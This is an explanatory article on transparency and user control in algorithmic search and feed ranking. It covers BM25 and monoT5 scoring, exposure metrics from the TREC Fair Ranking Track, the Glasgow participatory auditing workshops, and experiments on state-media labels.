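# Transparency and user control in algorithmic ranking: which metadata, filters and model labels help people audit and contest results

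## What is a ranking made of, and what could a user see or change?

Algorithmic ranking is the automatic ordering of items such as web pages, news stories, job applicants or posts. A search engine ranks items in response to a query. A social media feed or film recommender ranks them without a query, based largely on what a person clicked or watched before. Few people look far down any list, so the order determines much of what they read. Transparency means telling people about the items or their order, such as which country an article's sources come from, how many people viewed it, or which model ranked it first. User control means giving people a way to change the order, such as a filter or a choice of model.

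A text search engine typically consists of a collection, a candidate set, a ranking model and a display.

### From the collection to the page

The collection is everything the system can return. In the 2022 Fair Ranking Track at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), research teams submitted rankings for scoring. The collection was a copy of English Wikipedia with 6,460,210 articles. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* that the exercise cannot counteract biases in how articles come to exist. For example, if nobody has written an article about a particular Kenyan surgeon, reordering the results cannot add one.

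Running a large neural network on millions of documents for every query is too slow to be practical, so a faster method first selects a limited candidate set, and the large model reorders only those documents. Engineers call the first step first-stage retrieval or candidate generation, and the second step re-ranking.

The step that takes less compute usually uses BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the full formula. BM25 multiplies two numbers for each query word that appears in the document, then adds the products to get the document's score.

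A word's rarity is log((N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and df is the number that contain the word.

The frequency part of the score is tf × (k1 + 1) / (tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × length / average length)), where tf is how often the word occurs in this document, and k1 and b are settings that an engineer picks.

For example, a word that occurs in one document in a thousand has a rarity of about 6.9 (using natural logarithms), and a word that occurs in one in ten has a rarity of about 2.2. With common settings (k1 = 1.2, b = 0.75) and a document of average length, one occurrence has a frequency value of 1, two have 1.38 and ten have 1.96. The value can never exceed 2.2, so further repetitions soon add little. In a document twice the average length, one occurrence has a value of 0.71.

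Nothing else enters the score. Most systems strip word endings, so "doctor" matches "doctors", but a biography of "a celebrated surgeon" scores zero for the query "famous doctor". The survey calls this the vocabulary mismatch problem and gives the example of a searcher who types "tragic love story" when Shakespeare wrote about "star-crossed lovers". However, anyone who has the counts can redo the sum by hand and see which word raised a page's score.

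*Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (Nogueira et al., 2020) describes monoT5, a neural re-ranker. It is T5, a general language model, trained further on about 500,000 pairs of real search queries and passages that answer them. The input is the query, followed by the document's text and the cue "Relevant:", and the output is either "true" or "false". The system converts the model's scores for those two words into probabilities that add up to one and sorts the documents by the probability of "true". The model scores each document independently of the others.

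On a standard test of passage search, re-ranking BM25's top 1,000 results with T5 raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.184 to as much as 0.383. (This measure averages one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, so 1 is perfect.) But T5's scores are hard to explain. When Nogueira and colleagues replaced "true" and "false" with "apple" and "orange" and used all the training data, they got almost the same quality (0.358 against 0.355), so the words are arbitrary labels for a learned pattern. A document with a 0.97 probability of "true" has a high score, but a search page could not show that score as a sum over words.

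*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) compares BM25 and MonoT5 on a Wikipedia search page used in a series of auditing workshops in Glasgow. For the query "famous doctor", BM25 returned pages that merely shared words with the query, while MonoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 and filled the first ten places mostly with biographies. One researcher judged the top 100 results by hand and computed normalised discounted cumulative gain, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items are near the top. BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1. These scores rest on one person's judgments of one query, which was picked because it is hard for keyword matching. On "Tylenol", a brand name that needs no interpretation, BM25 scored 0.80 and MonoT5 scored 0.93.

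A user could not tell from the page that MonoT5, the semantic ranker, reordered only the 100 articles that BM25's keyword search retrieved. A biography that BM25 ranked 101st could not move up, however well it fitted the query.

The last part of a ranking is its display, which includes how many results appear, what the snippets show and what sits above the list. The display can change while everything behind it stays fixed. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment of this kind that The Washington Post ran in autumn 2024. Of 37,561 readers, 26,639 saw ordinary search results and 10,922 saw an AI-written answer above the results, with up to five articles cited. Both groups searched the same articles through the same retrieval system. An answer above the results may reduce clicks on them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found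 that people clicked a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview, Google's generated summary, and in 8% of visits to pages with one. That study was observational, so the queries that trigger a summary may simply be ones that need fewer clicks.

### Why position matters

People favour items higher in a list regardless of relevance, a tendency known as position bias. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) reviews eye-tracking and click studies, which found that most attention goes to the top result and drops off quickly after that. On average, few users go past what the screen first shows, around six or seven items on a desktop computer and fewer on a phone. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that the first Google result gets about 30% of clicks and the first page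 about 90%. The pattern largely persists when researchers reverse the order of the results, so relevance alone doesn't explain it.

Exposure turns this into a number. Each position gets a weight that stands for the attention it attracts, and a group's exposure is the sum of the weights of its items, usually expressed as a share of the total. Ideally the weight would be the fraction of users who actually examine that position, which is how *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines it. Outsiders rarely have that figure. Click records are often proprietary, eye-tracking studies are expensive, and results from one site may not carry over to another. So researchers assume a curve. The TREC organisers chose

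weight = 1 / log2(max(rank, 2))

The "max" prevents division by zero, since log2(1) is zero. As a side effect, ranks 1 and 2 get the same weight.

Take a list of five articles. The first, second and fourth are European, the third is Asian and the fifth African.

| Rank | Region | Weight | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Europe | 1.00 | 28% |
| 2 | Europe | 1.00 | 28% |
| 3 | Asia | 0.63 | 18% |
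| 4 | Europe | 0.50 | 14% |
| 5 | Africa | 0.43 | 12% |

The weights add up to 3.56 and Europe's come to 2.50, so Europe has 60% of the articles but about 70% of the exposure. Moving the African article to the top and the rest down one place lowers Europe's share of exposure to 58% and raises Africa's from 12% to 28%, with the same five articles on the page. A notice that said "3 of 5 results are European" would be the same in both cases.

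How much to trust the 70% depends on the curve used to model attention. A common alternative, 1 / log2(rank + 1), which *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes, also gives Europe 70%, but if attention halved at every step, Europe would have 84%. Sapiezynski and colleagues object to logarithmic weights for two reasons. First, the weights fall too slowly. On a list of 100 results, the last eight together count for more than the first, which doesn't match how people read. Second, the curve has no setting to adjust, so it treats a quick web search the same as a recruiter spending an afternoon reading CVs. The first problem affects TREC's own data, since one of its two tasks in 2022 asked for lists of 500 articles, where the last nine together count for more than the first. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) also reports that established assumptions about web search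 fail for carousels, the rows of items that people scroll sideways. Logarithmic weights do little harm on a five-item list but are a poor convention for a long feed.

Position bias also magnifies small differences in relevance scores. Two articles whose scores differ only in the third decimal place must still be listed one above the other, and the lower one gets less attention.

### What the metadata fields contain

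Metadata are facts about an item, as distinct from its content. Wikipedia is a good example of how people make them, because the TREC organisers documented every step and the Glasgow search page drew on the same collection. The organisers built nine fields in 2022. Four cover things a reader might want to know about a result: the region of the topic, the region of the sources, popularity and language coverage. The other five were gender and occupation for biographies, the age of the topic, the age of the article and the first letter of its title. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes only two fields for the previous year, the topic's continent and the gender of the person in a biography. In both years the organisers used the fields to score competing systems against a fairness target, not to inform readers.

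To assign each article's topic to a region, the organisers looked up the article in Wikidata, the structured database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, and mapped any countries they found there to United Nations regions such as Northern Europe or Western Africa. An article can have several regions or none. Only 74% of people in Wikidata have a country of citizenship listed, and the organisers could not easily tell whether the missing entries are spread evenly across the world.

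The region of the sources is where the works cited in an article come from, which can differ from the region the article is about. An article about Kenya can rest entirely on British newspapers. The organisers had to infer the region from each source's web address or publisher, using Wikidata, domain registration records and the ending of the address. They warn that this field is much more likely than the others to contain errors. When human assessors checked 90 web addresses that already had an inferred region, they agreed with it for 82. Assessors gave matching answers for 85 of the 101 publishers that were assessed more than once.

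One article in the data shows how much a single region label would leave out. The article has no known topic region, and its 134 sources include 50 from Northern America, 40 from Northern Europe, 2 from Western Asia and 42 of unknown region. A "Northern America" label would describe 37% of them.

Popularity is the number of page views in February 2022, excluding views by self-declared web crawlers and by any visitor that viewed more than 800 pages an hour. The organisers took the square root of each count, scaled it against the 99th percentile, and split the results into four levels (low, medium-low, medium-high and high) at 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Because of the square root, if an article at the 99th percentile had 10,000 views, "high" would begin at 2,500 views and "low" would cover everything under about 156.

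The language field records whether Wikipedia has the article in English only, in two to four languages, or in five or more. It is fairly reliable, since 99.92% of English articles have a Wikidata entry that links the editions together. But it is coarse, because an article in five languages gets the same label as one in all of Wikipedia's more than 300 languages.

### Disclosure, control and recourse

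With the parts and the fields in view, the possible interventions sort themselves by what happens to the list.

Disclosure adds information to a ranked list without changing the results or their order. Examples include source-country tags, view counts and model labels (text identifying the kind of model that ordered the results). *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), a study of how people verify news, mentions systems that add facts to the snippet under each result to help users judge credibility.

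User controls change the list for the person who uses them. A filter removes items that lack a chosen property. A model switch changes the ranking model, for example from MonoT5 to BM25. On a social network, the equivalent is often a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first.

Recourse is a way for someone who thinks a ranking is wrong to get it corrected, reviewed or explained. Unlike a filter, it needs a person or organisation with the power to act, and a correction can also change what everyone else sees.

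Users could see and change something in each part of the system, though some of these options are built much more often than others.

| Part | What a user could see | What a user could change or ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Which sources it includes, and their date | Adding or removing a source |
| Candidate set | Its size, and the method that picked it | The wording of the query, or a filter that acts before the cut |
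| Ranking model | Its name or type, sometimes its scores | A model switch |
| Display | Metadata beside each result | Sorting, filters on the results shown, hiding an AI answer |

A control's effect depends on where in the ranking process it acts. A filter for African articles that works on BM25's top 100 results can show only the African articles among those 100. If there are two, the user may conclude that Wikipedia has no more.

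A tool can help people audit a ranking without helping them contest it, or the reverse. An audit is a systematic check against a stated standard. If the standard is that no region should have more exposure than its share of the articles, the five-article list fails, because Europe has 70% of the exposure but only 60% of the articles. If the standard is that at least three continents should appear, the list passes. Neither check requires a response from the search company. The attention curve can also change the result. Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that the same ranking can appear biased for or against a group, depending on how users spread their attention. Contesting a ranking requires only a complaint and somebody obliged to deal with it. A shop owner who asks why her site has vanished from the results is contesting a ranking, even if she has audited nothing.

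### Four things a study might measure

Claims that a label or a filter "works" can mean four different things, and studies of ranking tools often measure only one of them.

The first is whether people noticed the country tag, or that most results came from one continent. Researchers measure this by asking people or tracking their eyes. They measure satisfaction by having people rate whether they liked the page, trusted it or felt in control. Measuring the list's content requires no participants once the list exists, since anyone can compute Europe's share of exposure before and after a filter, as above. The last is what people go on to believe or do, which researchers measure with opinion questions before and after a search, or with records of clicks, purchases and reading. The Google comparison, with its 15% and 8%, is an example of this last kind.

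A user can be delighted with a filter that leaves the top of the list unchanged, and a re-ranking can cut Europe's exposure by a third without any reader noticing. Noticing a skew is also not enough to protect a reader. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* notes that people often trust the majority viewpoint in their search results, which researchers call the Search Engine Manipulation Effect. A reader may see that four out of five results come from the same country and still adopt the opinion those four share.

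## What happened when people were given metadata, filters and a choice of model?

In November and December 2025, Rezk and colleagues put most of these disclosures and controls on a single search page and asked 21 people at the University of Glasgow to audit it. They wanted to learn which harms people notice when auditing a ranking and what hinders them. They call the method participatory auditing because the people a system affects set the standards for checking it.

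### Three workshops, four tasks

The researchers advertised on campus with posters and mailing lists. Applicants needed no knowledge of AI but had to express an interest in the topic. The researchers chose 21 of the 32 applicants, aiming for a mix of ages, backgrounds and reasons for coming. Most were students or university staff, but the group also included a software engineer and a retired educator. Seventeen of the 21 were under 35. Each participant attended one of three workshops, which had four, nine and eight people and lasted two and a half hours, and received £40.

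Each workshop opened with about 20 minutes of training on what an audit is. The group checked TikTok against Article 27(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain in plain language how their recommenders order content and to offer ways to change it. Participants then looked through the first 50 to 100 Wikipedia results for "chemist", and the facilitators asked whether anything was missing. Those results mix scientists with pharmacies, and the biographies lack variety in gender and ethnicity. Participants then wrote on sticky notes what mattered to them in search results.

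Participants then did four tasks on the researchers' own search page. In the first, they typed "famous doctor" and saw BM25's top ten results. In the second, they typed the same query and saw MonoT5's top ten on an identical page. The third task kept the query but added metadata and controls. The fourth returned to the plain page and showed only MonoT5's top five results for "Tylenol". Participants wrote comments on printed screenshots. They also stuck notes on a diagram of the search system where they wanted more information or a change.

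The expanded page in the third task let people switch between BM25, labelled "Generic Keyword Search", and MonoT5, labelled "AI-Powered Ranking". Even with these labels, people could not tell that MonoT5 depended on BM25's top 100. The page also listed each article's page country, source country, page views and available languages, and let people filter by these fields. An "auto-fairness" function reordered the results to equalise representation across the metadata.

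Rezk and colleagues do not define the two country fields. The nearest TREC fields are the region of the topic and the region of the sources. The researchers do not give the rule behind auto-fairness either. "Equal" could mean the same share for every region, which would give Oceania as much of the page as Europe, or shares in proportion to the collection, which would not. Equalising popularity is even odder, because someone who types "famous doctor" presumably wants the much-viewed articles, and an even split would push some of them down.

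### What people noticed

For the query "famous doctor", MonoT5 scored higher than BM25 on both discounted cumulative gain (1 against 0.09) and mean average precision (0.88 against 0.23), which falls whenever an irrelevant article ranks above a relevant one. The participants agreed that MonoT5's results were better, but they also noticed that the biographies were mostly of European men. A note from the second workshop read "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European." Relevance scores don't measure this lack of variety, since ten European men who were all famous doctors score as high as a more varied ten.

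This is weak evidence that metadata helps, though. Gender was not among the four fields, so people must have worked it out from names and snippets. Rezk and colleagues quote the note when they describe reactions to MonoT5, which people first saw on the plain page, so the European skew may also have been obvious before any country tag appeared. The "chemist" exercise had also just taught everyone to look for this kind of gap. The researchers write that the added features helped people recognise patterns of bias, but don't report how many people spotted something with the fields that they had missed without them.

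The lead researcher coded the transcripts and notes by theme, discussed the codes with colleagues and counted how often each one occurred.

| Theme | What people raised | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations before the tasks | Relevance | 22 |
| | Lack of bias | 15 |
| | Accuracy | 12 |
| | User control | 9 |
| Authority of the neural model | It seems to understand meaning | 19 |
| | Misplaced trust and undetected manipulation | 18 |
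| | Its weaknesses, once revealed | 11 |
| Transparency and recourse | Wish for control | 20 |
| | Where the collection comes from | 18 |
| | Ways to report or correct results | 9 |
| Wider effects of search | Narrow perspectives | 9 |
| | Misinformation and lost trust | 7 |
| | Concentration of power | 7 |

These are counts of occurrences, not of people, which is why relevance can reach 22 in a group of 21. They also partly reflect the facilitators' questions. The prompt for the first sticky notes suggested fairness, unbiased ranking, accuracy, transparency and relevance, and the three most common answers were all on that list. The facilitators also asked people whether they would want other controls, so the wish for control was prompted too. The table gives a rough idea of what a trained group talked about, but it doesn't measure what searchers want.

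In the closing discussion, one participant used a pie chart as an example, saying "you have to know what 100 looks like" to tell whether 20 is a lot. Country tags on ten results can show that eight are European. If eight in ten of Wikipedia's articles about doctors are also European, the ranking has added nothing to the skew, but if only four in ten are, it has doubled the European share. The researchers' page showed facts about individual results without this baseline for the whole collection, so people could see a pattern but could not tell whether the ranking or the collection had caused it.

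### Why filters felt like tape

People repeatedly tried to work out whether a problem began in the collection, the model or the display. A participant with a background in education recalled teaching students to check web addresses, and gave the example of a hostile page about Nelson Mandela that turned out to come from a Ku Klux Klan website. Knowing the source was enough to judge that page, but it often isn't enough to judge a ranked list, because the reader may still not know what the system left out.

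Many participants thought the filters acted too late, or on the wrong part of the system. One compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". A user who sees that nearly all the sources are American can filter them out on her own screen, but other people who run the same query will still get the original list. She also cannot add articles to the collection, change which 100 articles the keyword search fetches, or complain to somebody who has to reply.

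Rezk and colleagues argue from this that transparency without recourse risks "an illusion of accountability". People can diagnose a problem, and the tags and filters make it look as though users oversee the ranking, but nobody has to act on what they find. A provider could cite its metadata as proof of openness without fixing any faults. The researchers think an accountable system has to let people contest or correct a ranking as well as inspect it.

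The argument is sensible, but the workshops support only part of it. People did ask for ways to report bad results, but no version of the research prototype had a complaints channel, so the researchers could not observe what recourse adds. The word "illusion" also implies that users feel reassured, but these users saw the limits of the filters and complained about them. They had just spent 20 minutes auditing TikTok. Searchers who had not done so may be easier to reassure, but the workshops did not include any.

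### The harms people named

At the end of each workshop, the group listed the effects search can have on them, their communities and society. They then filled in a matrix linking those effects to the qualities they had named at the start, such as relevance or lack of bias. Rezk and colleagues used the concerns from all three workshops to build a taxonomy with four categories. The taxonomy includes both problems that occurred during the workshops and problems people feared would occur elsewhere, and the last column of the table below shows which are which.

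| Category | Examples of concerns | Did it occur in the workshops? |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (what people come to know) | Misinformation, confirmation bias, misplaced trust, a system that misreads the query | Partly. BM25 misread "famous doctor", and people trusted MonoT5 too much |
| Representational (who appears) | Missing perspectives, results that are all alike | Yes, in the biographies |
| Infrastructural (how the system is built and run) | Unknown sources, no recourse, openness to manipulation, a few powerful providers | Partly. The power of providers came up only in discussion |
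| Downstream social | Polarisation, stereotypes, exclusion, unfair advantage for content optimised with AI | No. People predicted these effects |

The researchers say their taxonomy differs from general lists of AI harms because it comes from people using a ranking, whereas other authors worked from incident databases and literature surveys. Their approach helps find problems that an expert might not think to measure. For example, participants objected to seeing Western sources repeatedly across many searches, which a relevance score for a single query cannot capture. But participants ran only two preset queries on the researchers' page, so this objection drew on their own experience of search elsewhere.

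### Trust in a model that works

In the last task, the researchers put a doctored result in the top five, and people largely accepted the list as genuine until facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely.

Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust people had developed in MonoT5. When BM25 returned poor results, people blamed a mechanical limit. One wrote that they didn't expect technology to know exactly what they meant. When MonoT5 returned biographies of doctors, people asked why the doctors were so alike but no longer questioned whether the ranking was working. The researchers call this "convincing wrongness", meaning the list is coherent enough that people do not look for faults in it.

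The workshop design leaves several other explanations possible. Participants all saw the doctored list last, at the end of about an hour of tasks, so some may have been tired. They all saw it under MonoT5 after that model had impressed them, and no group saw it under BM25 for comparison. The training may also have contributed, because it taught people to look for missing women and missing regions, and the researchers suggest that users who learn to look for some problems may overlook others.

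An experiment outside search makes the trust explanation more plausible. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them algorithmic recommendations of randomly assigned quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI, and on average they spent less time and effort. Random assignment means the difference can't come from more careful recruiters choosing the weaker tool. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that a good tool gives people less reason to stay attentive.

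In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a defect with no outward sign. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping "once I know it is doing a good job". Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The Glasgow participants reacted similarly when the facilitators revealed the doctored result, and they voiced most of their wider doubts about neural rankings only after that.

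People get fewer obvious signs of error from search than from programming. Broken code often crashes or fails a test, but a search engine that ranks badly still returns a normal-looking list of ten results.

Showing people the sources behind an answer does not reliably make them more careful. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 4,927 US adults read AI-written search answers on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. People trusted answers more, and were more willing to share them, when they included reference links. It made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. People who trusted the answers more also spent less time evaluating them, though this is a correlation. The experiment tested links rather than country tags, but it had the comparison group that the workshops lacked. It suggests that a source-country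 tag could make a list look well documented without leading anyone to check it.

### What the design can support

Rezk and colleagues designed the workshops to find out what people would raise, and they acknowledge putting depth of discussion ahead of statistical generalisation. The design worked for that purpose, but it can't show whether metadata, filters or a model switch help people audit a ranking.

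No group used the plain page throughout, so there is nothing to compare the expanded page with. People also received the four fields, the filters, the model labels and auto-fairness all at once, so if they did notice more, any of these could have been responsible. The researchers asked everyone to write down what they expected each control to do and then what it did, but the published findings don't include a tally comparing the two or a record of how often people used each control.

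Even with a control group, the study would have had too few participants to show whether the country tags helped. For example, 8 of 11 people with tags might have spotted the European skew, compared with 4 of 10 without them. If the tags made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The participants also talked to one another, so their observations were not independent.

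The researchers scored the relevance of the results but did not publish the share of exposure that went to each country or gender, before or after auto-fairness was applied. So readers can't tell how skewed the "famous doctor" results were, or whether auto-fairness changed the ranking near the top.

They also didn't ask for people's opinions before and after a search. Group discussion can't fill this gap, because people may not know that their views have changed. According to research reviewed in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), the Search Engine Manipulation Effect often works without people noticing, and it works particularly on those who had no strong opinion to begin with.

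The researchers name the preset queries and the campus recruitment as limitations. Few participants can have needed to find a famous doctor themselves, which makes it harder to judge whether a result is useful. The study also did not include content creators, whose pages a ranking can push out of view. However, the narrow sample strengthens one finding. Participants were mostly young, well-educated people who had said they were interested in the topic and had just been taught about auditing, yet they still accepted a manipulated list. Searchers without that preparation would probably do no better.

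### Follow-up work

The workshops are part of a larger project, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), which Rezk and colleagues' university partners list as running until January 2028. The project released a free audit tool in February 2026, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026). An organisation describes its AI system in plain language and invites people affected by the system to audit it. They identify possible impacts, choose ways to measure them and give the system a pass or a fail. The organisation then gathers the results and can draw up a plan of action. The tool goes some way towards the recourse that workshop participants wanted, but it depends on the organisation choosing to start an audit and act on the results.

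In a sister study, described in the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), 17 people without AI expertise audited two predictive tools in workshops. One tool forecasts which patients in Scotland will probably need hospital treatment, and the other analyses children's speech to help specialists understand their bonds with their caregivers. The participants easily identified potential problems but struggled to decide how to measure them. They responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples. They felt constrained by having to choose between pass and fail, and wanted a third option for impacts that fit neither. Neither announcement reports a trial with ranked search results, although the search company Istella is a partner in the project's work on media content.

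*Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2026) is the closest thing to a controlled version of the Glasgow workshops. Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues asked 60 people to look for gender bias in an image-captioning model. Each person used a basic interface, one with a tool for masking parts of an image, or one with a tool for filtering the captions. The interface affected what people noticed and how they interpreted the model's behaviour. The masking tool let people test which visual details changed a caption, while the filtering tool brought out broader differences in the language used for men and women. So filters can help people audit when they use them to sort the evidence and compare groups.

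## Does showing a result's country or language change how people judge it?

The country fields on the Glasgow search page had no published definition. A country tag can refer to at least four things: where an outlet has its headquarters, which government controls it, where the person running an account is, or where an article's references come from. The TREC field for the region of the sources covers only the last of these.

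One item can have a different answer to each question. *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) describes how websites repost stories from RT (formerly Russia Today), the Russian state broadcaster, until a story looks like an American outlet's own article. For example, a local news site in Ohio could run such a story, citing only RT, and an account in Nigeria could share it.

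| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where is the outlet based? | United States |
| Which government controls the outlet? | None |
| Where does the account that shared it operate? | Nigeria |
| Where do the references come from? | Russia |

A reader who saw only the correct tag "United States" would still misunderstand where the story came from. A warning label on RT's own channel wouldn't help, because it doesn't appear with the story on other websites.

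Government control is probably the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires judging editorial independence. TikTok considers, among other things, whether the government has attacked an outlet's staff and whether the outlet has contested state decisions in court. Outlets can appeal against TikTok's label. Funding alone is a poor test. In April 2023 Twitter put a "state-affiliated media" label on National Public Radio (NPR), an American broadcaster that gets some government money but whose charter keeps it independent.

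### Labels that name a government

YouTube began labelling state-funded channels in 2018, and Facebook and Twitter followed in 2020. Nassetta and Gross ran an early test of YouTube's label, which read "RT is funded in whole or in part by the Russian government". In April 2020 they randomly assigned 580 Americans, recruited through the paid-task site Mechanical Turk, to four groups. A comparison group watched a birdwatching guide. The other three watched an RT clip dismissing reports that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election, either without a label, with YouTube's label underneath, or with the label's text inside the video for ten seconds at the start and end. In July they repeated the experiment with 1,275 people and a clip accusing American media of inventing stories about Russian interference in the 2020 election.

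| Experiment | Label | Noticed a label | Knew RT was state-funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | YouTube's, grey, below the video | 38% | 36% |
| April | Inside the video | 75% | 48% |
| July | YouTube's, blue, below the video | 51% | 51% |
| July | Inside the video | 71% | 64% |

In April, people who saw YouTube's grey label were no more likely to know that RT was state-funded than people who saw no label. YouTube then changed the colour to blue, and in July the label raised the share who knew by 10 points. The two experiments used different people and different clips, but each had its own unlabelled group, so the colour change is a reasonable explanation for the difference. Even with the label inside the video, over a third of viewers did not know that RT was state-funded.

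The effect on belief is less certain. In July the unlabelled clip lowered people's trust in outlets like CNN and NBC by 5% compared with the birdwatching group. The drop was smaller and only marginally significant (p = 0.08) among people who saw YouTube's label, and undetectable among those who saw the label inside the video. But a drop that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. People who saw YouTube's label also watched on YouTube, with recommended videos beside the clip, while the others watched inside the survey.

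As a side effect, people who saw YouTube's label also said that in future they would have less trust in news from social media and from outlets they rarely came across. A label on one state broadcaster may therefore reduce trust in small, honest outlets.

*State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) tested Twitter's state media label, a line of small grey text under the account name. In May 2022, the researchers showed 2,555 American adults 16 tweets, one at a time, and asked how accurate a claim from each was, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). Six of the tweets carried the name of Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and three of those six were false. Only 12.6% of participants had heard of Global Times, about as many as claimed to know an outlet the researchers had invented. Because so few people knew the newspaper, the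 researchers could label it Chinese for one group, Serbian for another and simply "state-affiliated" for a third. A fourth group saw fact-check labels on the false tweets, and a fifth saw no labels.

| What people saw | Average rating of the false claims | Recalled that label and no other |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 1.92 | |
| "China state-affiliated media" | 1.99 | 14.6% |
| "Serbia state-affiliated media" | 1.98 | 31.3% |
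| "State-affiliated media" | 1.92 | 25.2% |
| A fact-check label, "False information" | 1.73 | 52.1% |

None of the state-media tags lowered belief in the false claims or trust in Global Times, and none had a measurable effect on belief in the true claims. For the three tags together, the largest reduction in belief that fits the data (at 95% confidence) is about 0.03 points, compared with 0.19 for the fact-check label. People already rated the false tweets "not very accurate" without a label, which left little room for a further drop, but the fact-check label still produced one.

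Betzer and colleagues think most people never noticed the grey text. In the China group, 14.6% remembered a state-media tag, only slightly more than the 11% who claimed to remember one in the group that saw no labels. The China group's figure is the least reliable, because a mistake in its materials put a fact-check label on one tweet and left the tag off another. The participants were paying attention, since 84% could pick out a tweet they had seen from a list. Someone scrolling through a feed would probably notice even less.

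The wording may also have misled people. Before the experiment, a third of participants said they had a moderate amount or a great deal of trust in state-affiliated media. Among them, the China and Serbia tags each raised belief in the false claims by about 0.12 points. Perhaps some readers take "state-affiliated" to mean official, but Betzer and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so the result is tentative.

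Labels seem to work better when they are clearer and easier to see. Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (2021), in *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, attached alerts such as "Determined by Twitter to be a Russian government account" to pseudonymous posts. The alerts, shown with a red symbol beneath the tweet, made people less likely to believe and share the messages. Unlike "state-affiliated media", this wording identifies the account's owner and implies that the account was hiding it.

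The country named on the label matters too. Betzer and colleagues describe an unpublished 2023 manuscript by Tao and Horiuchi, which found that tags for state media from authoritarian countries had no effect on perceived accuracy, while tags for state media from democracies made posts seem more accurate. Betzer and colleagues suggest that tags for countries such as Canada and Japan, which they didn't test, may explain why their own results differed. In *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski (2024) ran two randomised experiments on Facebook's "state-controlled media" label and analysed real engagement before and after Facebook introduced it. The label reduced engagement if people noticed it and had a negative view of the country. For Canada, which participants viewed positively, it may have increased engagement. More people noticed the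 label after training.

So a label needs to be visible, and readers then interpret it through what they already think of the country. Betzer and colleagues found no difference between the China and Serbia tags, although 41% of their participants had a favourable opinion of Serbia and only 19% of China. But few people noticed either tag, so the result is weak evidence about how opinions of a country affect judgment.

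### What happened when Twitter added and removed its labels

On 21 April 2023 Twitter (now X) removed all its state-media labels. Sadeghi, Brewster and Wang (2023), in *X's Unchecked Propaganda*, counted likes and reposts on 12 English-language accounts of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media in the 90 days before and after the change. The total rose by 70%, from 2.93 million to 4.98 million. The accounts posted about as often as before (62,551 posts before, 63,108 after), so engagement per post rose from about 47 to about 79. RT's engagement rose from 1.3 million to 2.5 million, accounting for more than half of the total increase. Engagement with Global Times rose by 26%.

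Sadeghi and colleagues, who work for the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, attribute the increase mainly to the missing labels, but also report other changes that could have caused it. From August 2020 until early 2023, Twitter kept state-affiliated accounts out of its recommendations, including the home timeline and search. Their posts started to appear in people's feeds when that policy ended. Nine of the 12 accounts also seem to have benefited from X's paid subscription, which boosts an account's posts. More people saw the posts, so more people would have liked them even if the labels had stayed. Sadeghi and colleagues had no comparison group of similar accounts that kept their labels.

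*The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (Liang, Zhu and Li, 2023) analysed 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts before and after Twitter introduced labels for state media accounts, and concluded that the labels reduced sharing. But Twitter stopped recommending state accounts in the same month, so people may have shared the tweets less because they distrusted a labelled source or because they saw fewer of its tweets.

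Betzer and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because everyone saw the same tweets and only the label changed. It suggests that the grey text did little by itself, so the change in recommendations probably explains much of the effect on Twitter. But participants rated only the tweets' accuracy, not whether they would share them, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect on sharing.

### X's account-location field

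In November 2025, X added an "About this account" page to user profiles. It shows the country or region where X thinks the account operates, inferred from internet addresses, and how often the username has changed. It also shows a warning if the person may be using a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a connection appear to come from another country. Users can choose to show a region, such as South Asia, instead of a country.

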